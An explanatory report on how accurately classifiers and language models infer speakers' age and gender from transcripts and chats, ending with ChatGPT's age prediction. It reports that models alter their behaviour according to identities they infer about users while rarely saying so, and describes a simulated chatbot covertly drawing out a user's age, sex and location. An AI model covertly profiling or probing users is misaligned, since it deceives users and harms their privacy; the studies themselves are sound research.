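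If they tested 100 speakers, 92% means eight mistakes. Another 100 people of the same ages might have produced four mistakes, or fourteen. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of a study, about 95 in every 100 such ranges would contain the true accuracy. One version that works well for small samples is the Wilson interval. For an accuracy of *p* among *n* test speakers, its two ends are

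( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

where *z* is 1.96. The right value of *n* is unclear here. Ten-fold cross-validation would test about 100 speakers once each, while an even split into training and test data would test about 50, and the paper mentions both.

| Speakers tested | Correct at 92% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 81–97% |
| 100 | 92 | 85–96% |
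| 300 | 276 | 88–95% |
| 1,000 | 920 | 90–94% |

Even the widest of these ranges is far above 50%, so the classifier can tell the two groups apart in this collection. The sample is too small to show whether it misclassifies one speaker in six or one in twenty. Testing 300 speakers would help, but the researchers found only 56 people aged 70 or over in the corpus.

The results table gives BERT's 100% accuracy a standard error of 0.00 because BERT made no errors in the sample, but its true accuracy is still uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval for 100 correct answers out of 100 runs from 96% to 100%, and for 50 out of 50 it starts at 93%.

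### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error, assuming the test speakers are drawn independently from the population of interest. The Spoken BNC2014 doesn't meet that assumption. Love and colleagues describe their recruitment as opportunistic. Volunteers recorded whomever they chose, and when a group was scarce, as elderly people were, the team tried to attract more of its members through advertisements, university campaigns and press releases.

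Because the volunteers mostly recorded friends and relatives, several of the 56 oldest speakers may belong to one family or social circle. If the classifier tends to be right or wrong about relatives together, 100 speakers provide less evidence than 100 strangers would. For example, if they came in families of four, with a correlation of 0.2 between the results for any two relatives, they would provide as much evidence as about 63 independent speakers, and the interval would widen from 85–96% to 83–97%.

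Family ties can also inflate the estimate itself. Liesenfeld and colleagues did not control for the language of particular conversations, so the program may have learned a family's topics from one relative and used them to label another. No formula for the interval corrects this bias, and adding more families of the same kind would narrow the interval without removing it.

The interval also doesn't cover the choice of training speakers, because it is calculated for a fixed classifier. With fewer than 100 people in the training data, a different set of volunteers could have produced noticeably different weights. Tang notes that graduates and people from the higher social grades are overrepresented in the corpus.

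### Leaving out the middle ages

Liesenfeld and colleagues used an extreme-groups design, which compares the two ends of a scale and drops everyone in between. They dropped speakers aged 19 to 69, which left 105 of their 670 speakers, or about one in six. By Tang's figures, half of the speakers in the corpus are between 22 and 55. The classifier can only label speakers "young" or "old", so it has no correct label for anyone in that range, such as a 45-year-old.

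The design is reasonable for finding out which habits of speech vary with age, because differences are largest between the extremes. But it gives little indication of how often a program would be right about members of the public. The youngest person in the corpus is two, so the "young" group could have included small children, whose speech is easy to tell apart from that of older adults.

Similar designs are common in research on written text. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, describes a widely used collection of blogs by people aged 13 to 17, 23 to 27 and 33 to 47, and reports that its creators removed the ages in between to simplify the task.

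Blogs also show how much the gap matters. In *Age Prediction in Blogs*, Rosenthal and McKeown (2011) classified 11,521 American blogs written by people in three age groups, using their words, style and online behaviour, such as how often they posted.

| Groups compared | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 18–22 and 38–42 | 94.5% |
| 18–22 and 28–32 | 80.5% |
| 28–32 and 38–42 | 72.1% |
| All three groups | 67% |

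Rosenthal and McKeown did slightly better with groups 20 years apart than Liesenfeld and colleagues did with groups at least 52 years apart. The comparison is loose because Rosenthal and McKeown studied blogs rather than talk and had thousands of bloggers to learn from. Still, it suggests that 92% is unsurprising for groups so far apart in age. Rosenthal and McKeown also report that Tam and Martell, in an earlier experiment on chat messages, distinguished teenagers from people in their thirties or older with over 90% accuracy, but from people in their twenties with at most 76%.

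The same age gap is also harder to detect later in life. In the blogs, a ten-year difference was easier to detect between the two younger groups than between the two older ones. *Computational Sociolinguistics* gives a likely reason. Teenagers use the most non-standard language, partly because of peer pressure, while adults move towards standard language because they want to be taken seriously. The speech of a 15-year-old and a 20-year-old may therefore differ much more than that of a 40-year-old and a 45-year-old.

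*TextAge* (2024) shows that performance can fall sharply when age categories become narrower. It reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a group's members that a program finds with the share of its answers for that group that are right. The language model RoBERTa scored 0.96 at separating underage from adult authors. When naming age bands, it scored 0.93 for young children but 0.19 for teenagers, because it recognised only 11% of them. It scored between 0.36 and 0.58 for each decade from the twenties to the fifties, and zero for people in their sixties and seventies.

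### Dividing everyone at 40

Garera and Yarowsky kept callers of every age in the Fisher corpus and divided them into those aged 40 or under and those over 40, so the program had to classify people of 39 and 42 as well as those of 20 and 70. It correctly classified 82.3% of conversation sides using words and short phrases alone, and 84.0% with the partner model and turn-taking features, against a baseline of 62.6%.

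Their test set also allows firmer claims, because it has 2,008 conversation sides from 1,000 people, none of whom appear in the training data. Even if the calls are counted as only 1,000 independent cases, the 95% interval runs from 82% to 86%. Families are also much less of a problem than in the British corpus, because the callers were mostly strangers to each other.

Part of this accuracy comes from callers who said how old they were. Garera and Yarowsky left in phrases such as "I'm forty" to give the word-based model every advantage. Six of the 50 strongest cues are such statements or fragments of them. "I'm thirty" was the strongest sign of a younger caller, and "I'm forty" the second strongest sign of an older one. Both would also match longer ages, such as "I'm thirty-four" or "I'm forty-six". Such phrases are probably rarer among relatives, who already know each other's ages. Garera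 and Yarowsky give no result without these phrases, so we can't tell how far accuracy would fall.

### Estimating age in years

A dividing line at 40 treats an error about a 41-year-old as seriously as one about an 80-year-old. Nguyen, Smith and Rosé (2011), in *Author Age Prediction from Text using Linear Regression*, avoided this by predicting age as a number. Their program starts from a constant and adds a weighted sum of features:

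predicted age = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is the frequency of a word, a grammatical pattern or a category of words, such as anger words. The weights *β* are chosen to make the squared errors small, with a penalty on the size of the weights that sets most of them to zero. Nguyen and colleagues pooled each Fisher caller's conversations, about 3,400 words per person, then trained on 5,957 people and tested on 2,980 others. They also used blogs and posts from an online breast cancer forum.

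The studies report two measures. The mean absolute error is the average difference in years between predicted and true ages, in either direction. The correlation, *r*, shows how closely predictions rise and fall with true age, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. A program can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it guessed that everyone was exactly 20 years younger than they were, its correlation would be 1 but its mean absolute error would be 20 years.

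On Fisher, the best version had a correlation of 0.74, which means its predictions accounted for 55% of the variation in age, and a mean error of 6.8 years. Errors were larger for the oldest people, probably because there were few of them to learn from. The program also used the speaker's gender, which a transcript may not supply, to correct for men's tendency to sound older than they are. One would expect that tendency, since "uh" is typical of both men and older people.

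An average error means little unless it is compared with the error of a simple guess. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on recordings of 28 children aged 5 to 10. The model's mean error was 1.5 years, while answering "seven" for every child would have given 1.1. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.54 with the children's ages, so they still contained some information about age. Age was harder to infer from transcripts. Given the text of speech from a different group of children, aged 8 to 11, two models put more than half of them above 13.

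Nguyen and colleagues don't give the error of a constant guess for Fisher, but it can be estimated from their program's error of 6.8 years and correlation of 0.74. If ages and errors follow bell curves, guessing the average age for everyone would be wrong by 6.8 / √(1 − 0.74²), or about 10 years. The program therefore removes about a third of the error, which is less than the correlation may suggest.

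Under the same assumption, an extreme-groups design raises accuracy without any change to the program. Given equal numbers of people aged 35 and 45, the best cut-off on the program's predictions would put about 67% of them in the right group. That figure would rise to about 81% for ages 20 years apart and about 98% for ages 50 years apart.

A wide spread of ages inflates correlations too. The correlation was 0.70 for the blogs, 0.74 for Fisher and 0.54 for the forum. When Nguyen and colleagues pooled the predictions from all three collections, it rose to 0.83, although no prediction had improved. Pooling widened the range of ages, because many bloggers were young and many forum members were older.

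### Moving the program to another collection

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for signs of age common to all three collections. They gave each feature four weights, one shared by all the collections and one specific to each, and training determined which to use. Shared signs of a younger person included "like", "just" and "mom", while those of an older person included "years", "granddaughter" and "grandchildren". Among callers in Fisher, "well" and "retired" also indicated an older speaker.

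The researchers then discarded the specific weights and kept the 510 shared features. They tested these features twice, once with their existing weights and once after retraining on each collection.

| Version | Blogs | Fisher calls | Breast cancer forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and specific features | *r* 0.70, error 4.2 years | *r* 0.74, error 6.8 years | *r* 0.54, error 6.5 years |
| Shared features, weights unchanged | *r* 0.63, error 5.3 years | *r* 0.65, error 12.0 years | *r* 0.46, error 17.5 years |
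| Shared features, retrained | *r* 0.63, error 4.6 years | *r* 0.65, error 7.9 years | *r* 0.49, error 6.9 years |

On Fisher, retraining left the correlation unchanged but cut the error from 12.0 years to 7.9. An error of 12 years is probably worse than guessing the average age for everyone. Before retraining, the program could already put callers in roughly the right order of age, but its constant *β*₀ was wrong for them. The constant is 22 years in a program trained on the blogs alone and 46 in one trained on the forum, and no single value suits both. Anyone who applies such a program to new transcripts would therefore need some speakers of known age to adjust it.

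Examples that Nguyen and colleagues picked by hand show what the program relied on. It put a 73-year-old caller who talked about retirement and six grandchildren at 73.3, and a 19-year-old caller who often said "like" and "kinda" at 17.4. It put a 47-year-old blogger at 34, perhaps because he was celebrating his first Father's Day and wrote "father" so often. Words about family and work indicate a stage of life, which people reach at different ages. A 19-year-old on the cancer forum described herself as very young, but the program put her at 35, apparently because she wrote more formally than most people her age.

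### Five age groups in British conversation

Tang used the Spoken BNC2014 and kept the middle age groups. He divided speakers into children up to 12, teenagers, young adults of 20 to 35, adults of 36 to 55, and people aged 56 or over. He joined everything each person said into one document, so no speaker appeared in both the training and the test data. He tried five kinds of classifier on five sets of features.

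A support vector machine using only words gave the best result, 72.6%. Hesitations, words such as "well" and a formality score gave 62.3% without other features, and combining every kind of feature gave 70.8%, slightly less than words alone. Two classifiers given only vocabulary variety and average word length scored 39.6%. Their other scores show that they put everyone in the largest group, so 39.6% is the baseline.

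Tang doesn't state the number of test speakers, but all 25 accuracies are multiples of 1/106, which suggests there were 106. The best classifier would then have classified 77 of them correctly, an accuracy of 72.6% with a 95% interval from 63% to 80%. The two-point loss from adding the other features amounts to two people. Because 72.6% is the highest of 25 noisy results on the same speakers, it probably also owes something to luck. It would be fairer to choose the classifier on one group of speakers and measure its accuracy on another.

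| Test, whole speaker or one call | Ages to tell apart | Baseline | Accuracy | 95% interval | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liesenfeld and colleagues | Up to 18, or 70 and over | 50% | 92% | 81–97% | 84% |
| Garera and Yarowsky | Up to 40, or over 40 | 63% | 84% | 82–86% | 57% |
| Tang | Five groups, all ages | 40% | 73% | 63–80% | 55% |

The two studies that excluded no speakers cut the baseline's errors by just over half. Tang's classifier placed most of the speakers it misclassified in an age group next to their own, which fits the idea that language changes gradually with age. It did best on young adults, the group with the most training data. Having speakers' relatives in the training data may also have helped, since Tang put no speaker in both the training and test sets but doesn't mention doing the same for conversations. On American podcast transcripts, Tsaprazlis and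 colleagues found that general-purpose models could hardly judge whether two speakers belonged to the same age group.

### Ageing or generation?

A word can be typical of young people for two reasons. People may use it when they are young and drop it later (age grading), or one generation may have adopted it and kept it for life (generational change). *Computational Sociolinguistics* points out that recordings from a single period can't separate the two. In recordings from one year, everyone aged 18 was also born at about the same time.

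A classifier stays accurate for longer if it relies on words tied to a stage of life rather than to a generation. Teenagers who took part in the Spoken BNC2014 between 2012 and 2016 are now roughly 23 to 32. If a program learned from them that "exams" indicates youth, that should still work, because today's teenagers sit exams too. If it learned a word particular to their generation, it will now label people in their late twenties as under 18, and it may miss actual teenagers, who have words of their own. Wieling and colleagues' evidence links "um" to a recent year of birth, which makes "um" a generational cue.

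The resulting error grows every year. Suppose a program trained on the Fisher calls of 2003 bases a quarter of its age estimate on generational cues and the rest on cues to stage of life. A person who is 50 in 2026 was 27 in 2003, so the generational cues would indicate an age of 27 and the others an age of 50. The program would estimate 44, which is about six years too low, an error nearly as large as its average error when it was new.

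Swearing shows both kinds of change. In British conversations from the early 1990s, it was most frequent among people in their twenties and then declined with age. Two decades later those people were in their forties, but the peak was still among speakers in their twenties, which is consistent with age grading. The choice of words changed, however. "Bloody" fell to about a fifth of its earlier rate, while "shit" roughly doubled. A program that counted all swear words together would probably have stayed more accurate than one that relied on particular words. But people in the 1990s mostly didn't know when they were being recorded, which could account for some of the difference between the two periods.

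Rosenthal and McKeown tried to find generations directly by classifying bloggers as born before or after a given year, for every year from 1975 to 1988. The classification was significantly more accurate at 1977, 1979 and 1982 to 1984 than at other years, with about 80% accuracy for 1979 and 82% for 1984. People born in those years were at college when instant messaging, text messages, blogs and social networks were spreading, and Rosenthal and McKeown conclude that these technologies changed how people write. But each blogger's latest post came from 2009 or 2010, so dividing bloggers at 1984 also divided them at about age 26. Leaving college and starting work could produce the same pattern.

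Within each of Nguyen and colleagues' three collections, the old and the young belong to different generations, and the program learned partly from that difference. The researchers thought generational effects were less likely in their results because all their texts came from 2002 to 2011. That short period makes the collections easier to compare, but it doesn't remove the generational difference within each one.

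None of these studies trained an age classifier on one decade's conversations and tested it on another's. Such a test is possible because Love and colleagues designed the Spoken BNC2014 for comparison with its predecessor from the early 1990s and sorted its speakers into the same age bands. Researchers could train a classifier on the older conversations and see whether it systematically underestimated the newer speakers' ages.

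## What can current language models infer from transcripts?

Boulis and Ostendorf trained their classifier on thousands of callers whose gender was known. With a general-purpose language model, a user can paste in a transcript and ask for the speaker's gender or age without first training the model on labelled speakers. The model can answer because it has learned to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, including a great deal about who people are and how they talk.

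*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a typical request. The request describes the model as an expert investigator playing a guessing game, supplies one person's Reddit comments and names the trait to guess. The model must reason step by step and then give its three best guesses. The request includes no information about how a typical woman or a typical 50-year-old sounds.

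### Reddit comments and ChatGPT histories

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine language models could infer eight traits of 520 Reddit users from their comments. GPT-4 did best, with 97.8% accuracy for sex and 78.3% for age.

The researchers produced the correct labels themselves by reading each person's comments and the names of the forums where they appeared. They scored the models only on labels of which they were at least "quite certain", which by their counts left 279 people for sex and 120 for age. GPT-4 therefore agreed with a human reader on the sex of about 273 of the 279 people. The score for sex excluded the other 241 users, whose comments presumably revealed less. If GPT-4 had been right about half of them, as expected from random guessing, its accuracy for all 520 would have been about 76%.

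Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had better records to check inferences against. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age, gender and country. They then removed every message in which their filter found a direct statement about age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, such as one beginning "As a single mother". The telephone studies had left such statements in.

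They asked Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B to guess from what remained. The table gives weighted F1 scores, which average the groups' F1 scores, weighted by group size.

| Method | Gender | Four age groups |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Conventional feature-based classifier | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The language model clearly beat the conventional classifier on gender but barely did so on age. It correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. Its overall accuracy on gender was 76%, compared with 66% for always answering "male". At the same rates, its accuracy would be about 70% in a group with equal numbers of women and men. It was right about the age of roughly 52% of users, but wrong about all 59 users who were 45 or over.

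The model wrote a short reason before each guess, and Zaman and Garimella analysed 600 of these reasons. Questions about Linux, software engineering or finance led it to answer "male", and contemporary interests led it to answer "young", even when a user over 45 was discussing 3D modelling software. Chen, Roth and Falenska's trained classifiers had a similar weakness on topics that one gender wrote about more. Although the language model learned its associations from general text instead of a labelled sample, it and the classifiers both failed on people whose interests were unusual for their group.

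### Do two podcast speakers share a label?

The most detailed test on transcribed speech is SPARC, which Tsaprazlis and colleagues released in October 2026. It draws on two collections of English podcasts, which together include 12,509 speakers and more than 1.5 million utterances.

In each SPARC trial, a model reads about 200 words from one speaker and up to 20 utterances from another, then judges whether the two share a label for sex (female or male) or age (under 30, 30 to 60 or over 60). It is not asked to name either speaker's sex or age. A language model answers with a number from 0 (certainly different) to 100 (certainly the same) and is instructed to focus on style.

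Tsaprazlis and colleagues tested the language models GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B this way, along with five simpler systems that measure how similar two texts are. Four of these are neural networks that turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning or style. The fifth compares weighted counts of words and word pairs. None of the five was trained on sex or age labels, so their results show whether general similarity is enough to infer sex or age, but not how well a classifier trained for the task could do.

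The table gives equal error rates for the three language models and two of the embedding systems on the smaller podcast collection, which has 2,344 speakers. Chance is 0.5, and lower is better.

| System | Sex, different episodes | Sex, same episode | Age, different episodes | Age, same episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.377 | 0.437 | 0.459 | 0.496 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.420 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.542 |
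| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.486 | 0.516 |
| SentenceBERT (embedding) | 0.484 | 0.508 | 0.469 | 0.461 |
| PCM (embedding) | 0.490 | 0.501 | 0.447 | 0.440 |

Only GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B were clearly better than chance at judging a speaker's sex. No system did much better than chance on age, though an embedding system did slightly better than the others.

The same-episode columns control for topic. Two people in one episode usually discuss the same things, so shared subject matter no longer helps to tell whether their labels match. GPT-5-mini's error rate for sex rose from 0.377 to 0.437, which suggests that it had relied partly on topic. Llama-3.3-70B's rate hardly changed.

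Another comparison shows how strongly a shared episode can mislead a model. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues took all the same-sex pairs from one episode and all the mixed pairs from different episodes, GPT-5-mini's error rate was 0.222. When they reversed the arrangement, it was 0.589, worse than chance. The model apparently still treated similar content as a sign of similar speakers, despite the instruction to focus on style.

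### From shared labels to single speakers

An error rate for pairs is hard to compare with the accuracies of earlier classifiers, which labelled one person at a time. A simple model connects them. Suppose a program reads each speaker's sex correctly with probability *a* and then checks whether its two readings match. It judges the pair correctly if both readings are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

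*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Setting this equal to 1 − *e*, where *e* is the error rate for pairs, and solving for *a* gives

*a* = (1 + √(1 − 2*e*)) / 2

For GPT-5-mini, *e* is 0.377, so *a* is about 0.75. The same-episode rate of 0.437 gives 0.68, and Llama-3.3-70B's rates both give about 0.70.

The conversion assumes equal numbers of women and men, equal accuracy for both, and independent errors. The first assumption is nearly true, since 52% of the speakers in this collection have the label "male". The second may not be true, because Llama-3.3-70B recognised men much better than women in the ChatGPT histories. The third is doubtful within an episode, because a model might label two people "male" if they are discussing engineering. The formula is also very sensitive near chance, where an error rate of 0.49 for pairs already implies 57% accuracy for individuals.

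With those reservations, 75% is a respectable result from so little text and no labelled examples. Gillick's trained program reached 73% with 500 words of telephone talk, though its baseline was 61%. Boulis and Ostendorf reached a much higher 92.5% on Fisher, but with longer transcripts in which speakers revealed a lot about themselves.

### How good are the podcast labels?

In SPARC, software inferred the podcast speakers' sex and age from their voices; the speakers did not report either themselves. Tsaprazlis and colleagues had three people listen to 50 recordings for each trait and compared the majority opinion with the software's label. The majority opinion matched the label on 98% of the recordings for sex but only 64% for age. The listeners also often disagreed with one another about age, with agreement between 60% and 76%.

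Such noisy labels could hide a real ability to infer age. Even a program that could tell from the words exactly which age group the listeners would choose would have an equal error rate of about 0.42 against the software's labels, if the three groups were equal in size and the disagreements fell evenly on the two wrong groups. The best system reached 0.44. The calculation is rough because about three-quarters of the speakers in this collection are in the middle group, but it means that the near-chance results are weak evidence that transcripts conceal age.

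There is other evidence that language models struggle with age in transcripts, since the two that Stewart and colleagues tested often overestimated children's ages.

The results for sex also depend on the set-up. Each language model received one version of the instructions and answered each trial once, and GPT-5-mini ran with low reasoning effort. A better prompt or more reasoning might extract more information about sex from the same words.

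### The formal seventeen-year-old

Nguyen and colleagues' program estimated a 19-year-old's age as 35 because the person wrote formally. Lee (2026) tested whether recent language models make the same kind of mistake in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* The test used three handwritten answers to an extra-credit question in a college biology course, "What is happiness? Are you happy?", by a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man.

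Lee asked six models to label each of three people's answers as 17 and male, 28 and female, or 45 and male. The 17-year-old wrote 56 careful words about how interpretations of happiness vary, ending "I am unsure if I am happy". The 45-year-old wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. Random guessing would get a third of the labels right on average.

The table shows the results when Lee did not say where the answers came from. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models estimated the 17-year-old's age without labels to choose from. Lee accepted a single figure within three years of 17 or a range that included 17.

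| Model | Labels correct | Average stated confidence | 17-year-old's answer given to an adult | Age estimate accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% | 0% |

The three weakest models usually attributed the 17-year-old's answer to the 28-year-old woman. The stronger models were much better at matching answers to writers than at estimating an age, so part of their success at matching probably came from ruling out the other two writers.

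The models' stated confidence was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Across all versions of the matching test, Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was slightly higher when its answer was right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, it was higher when the answer was wrong, and the other two models showed no reliable relationship between confidence and accuracy.

The wording of the request affected some models' accuracy. When Lee told the models that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Reminding the models that writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. Neither change had a detectable effect on the three weakest models.

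Lee presents this as a case study because the three texts are deliberately atypical. They show that a model can mistake formality for maturity, but not how often this happens. The large number of trials doesn't help estimate that frequency, since every trial uses the same three texts. Claude Fable 5's 94% measures how consistently it matched these three people, and its accuracy on three others could be quite different. Lee also has no results from human readers, who might well have made the same mistake.

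### What a chatbot infers about its user

A chatbot may infer its user's gender or age without being asked. Researchers call these inferences, taken together, the user model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives an example in which an invented user says they like going to the gym and lifting heavy weights. The researchers had the model fill in a Wikipedia-style fact box about that user, and the entry for gender was "Male".

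Researchers also look for these inferences inside the model using probes, which are small classifiers whose inputs are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) applied probes to Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Each probe was a logistic regression that used these numbers instead of word counts. The researchers could also shift the model's apparent estimate of its user by adding a multiple of another probe's weights to the numbers.

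These probes identified the user's age group with 98% accuracy and gender with 94%. To test whether such figures show that the model had inferred these traits, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained an ordinary classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. It reached 98% for age and 92% for gender, and the difference for gender is within the margin of error. The probes may therefore have recovered only what was already obvious from the wording.

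The wording was obvious because language models wrote the conversations while playing users with an assigned age or gender. When Garg trained the word-count classifier on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on those from Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 88% for age and 76% for gender, so some of the cues were specific to the model that wrote the text. Garg concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish that Llama-2-Chat has a model of the user, though it may still have one.

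Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, predicted personal attributes such as age from part of the internal state that some newer models keep after reading someone's text. The predictions also worked for writers outside the training data. But the writers were synthetic, and the baseline used only the training labels, so it does not show how well simple word counts would have done.

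### Do the answers change?

Another approach is to test whether a chatbot treats users differently. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) added the same yes-or-no question, such as a request for medical advice, to a conversation with a male user and one with a female user, then compared the probabilities that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave to "yes" and "no". The models' answers changed with the way users talked.

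When a model's answer changes with the user's phrasing, the model may be responding directly to the phrasing rather than inferring the user's gender. *It's How You Ask* (2026) separated these explanations by varying whether the phrasing was typical of women or men and whether the user signed off with a female or male name. Probes could tell the two kinds of phrasing apart with more than 97% accuracy at best, but could tell male from female names with only 72% accuracy. Only the phrasing affected the models' output. If the models had been relying on an inferred gender, the names would probably have affected it too.

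Topic is another possible explanation. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) controls for it with 50 sets of matched dialogues written by GPT-4o. Within each set, the assistant's turns cover the same topics, while the user's turns contain different hints about gender, age or race, such as a hobby or a food. Every dialogue ends with the same request for five films, so any difference in the recommendations must come from the hints.

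Users may not notice when a model adapts to traits it has inferred about them. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Zhong et al., 2026) found that leading models changed their behaviour according to the identity they inferred but rarely mentioned it. The effect on users is largely unknown. *Tailored to you* (2026) studies chatbots that adapt to traits people have stated, and lists adaptation to inferred traits as an important research gap.

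### Typed chat compared with transcribed speech

Most evidence on how well language models infer gender and age comes from typed text. Transcripts differ from typed text in ways that could make the inference easier or harder.

The chat histories in Zaman and Garimella's study averaged roughly a thousand user messages each. When the model inferred a user's gender correctly, the first 5% of the history was typically enough for a stable answer, whereas age typically required 70%. People also use ChatGPT for help with work and study, so their messages reveal occupations and interests that might never come up in family conversation.

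Unlike someone reading a finished transcript, a chatbot can also ask questions. Staab and colleagues simulated this by instructing one copy of GPT-4 to chat pleasantly while finding out where a user lived and their age and sex. A second copy played the user and was told not to reveal these details. The first copy was right about sex 67.9% of the time and about age 49.6% of the time. Real people might be more or less careful than the simulated user.

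Transcripts have clues that typed chat lacks, such as fillers, backchannels and the words of the other speaker, who may use the person's name or ask about "your husband". SPARC probably captured few hesitations, because its transcripts came from speech recognisers and Tsaprazlis and colleagues kept an utterance only if two recognisers agreed on at least 90% of the words. If one recogniser wrote down "um" and "uh" and the other left them out, that rule would have removed the most hesitant speech.

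Some newer models process the recording itself, which makes gender much easier to identify. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested eight such models. On one set of recordings, seven recognised at least 78% of the women and 80% of the men, while the eighth labelled most men as women. Age was harder to identify, even with the voice. One model recognised every young speaker but no elderly ones, and the most balanced model recognised 75% of the young speakers and 88% of the elderly.

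The newest models remain largely untested at inferring a speaker's gender and age from a transcript alone. Lee's study includes leading models from 2026, but its three texts are written answers. SPARC uses speech, but its language models are smaller or older, and its labels come from software. None of these studies tested a leading 2026 model on ordinary conversations between people and checked its guesses against the speakers' self-reported gender and age.

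Such a test could use the Fisher and Spoken BNC2014 transcripts, with the same speakers that earlier classifiers labeled. Researchers could run it once on the full transcripts and once with names, stated ages and words for spouses removed, to separate what people disclose from how they talk. They would also have to check whether the model had seen the transcripts in training.

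## Who makes such inferences, and what harm can they do?

Call centres, meeting-transcription services, makers of voice assistants, chatbot companies and language researchers hold transcripts. Any of them could infer speakers' gender and age using a classifier like Garera and Yarowsky's or a language model. Much less is publicly known about which of them do so.

| Holder of transcripts | Evidence about inferring gender or age | Status |
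|---|---|---|
| Call centres | Garera and Yarowsky suggested using their classifier to route calls | Proposal |
| Meeting-transcription services | They produce text with speaker labels, which a customer could feed to a classifier | Capability |
| Voice assistants | Liesenfeld and colleagues had voice technology and user modelling in mind | Proposal |
| Chatbot companies | OpenAI predicts whether ChatGPT users are under 18 | In use since January 2026 |
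| Researchers | Software gave most of SPARC's podcast speakers a sex and an age group | Done for research |

The first three rows don't show that companies refrain from such inferences, because a caller can't tell whether software chose her agent based on how she talks. A company could route calls this way for years without outsiders noticing.

Researchers infer gender and age openly, usually to measure how well it can be done. When speakers have given their own details, as in the Fisher corpus, a classifier's guess gives researchers no new information. SPARC's podcast speakers had not given their details, so a guess could add information about them that researchers did not already have.

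### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. The listed signals are how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. If the model is unsure or lacks information, the user gets the more restricted version.

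Since August, that version has been a separate product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically places people in it if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The product limits sexual and violent content, and its chatbot is not supposed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers don't have to open a new account or change a setting, OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget in remarks quoted in Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

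None of the January signals requires reading a conversation, but the current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, lists "general topics you talk about" as its first example of a signal. OpenAI updated the page on 7 October 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026) ("OpenAI adds automatic age detection to ChatGPT and will switch under-18s to teen mode").

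OpenAI therefore uses the content of messages, at least to work out their topics. It hasn't disclosed whether the system also uses style, such as the choice between "like" and "well". TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* says the company also uses occasional "language analysis", but gives no details.

Topic is a risky clue to age because a mother who asks for help with her son's algebra, or a teacher who plans lessons for 12-year-olds, will discuss the same things as a child. Style can also mislead, as it did with Lee's formal 17-year-old.

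The system can override the birth date a user gave at registration. It also repeats its predictions, so an adult can be moved to the teen version even after months of using the ordinary one. If the system wrongly flagged 1% of adults each month, and the errors were independent, 11% would be flagged at least once in a year. Errors about the same person are surely correlated, so the real figure would be smaller.

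### What is known about its errors

OpenAI gives no error rate in either the January announcement or the help page, where it says only that age prediction "is not perfect". The only available figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites that report, the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so if that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million would be put in the adult version. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, gives the same percentage from the same report. Neither article gives what share of adults the system mistakes for minors.

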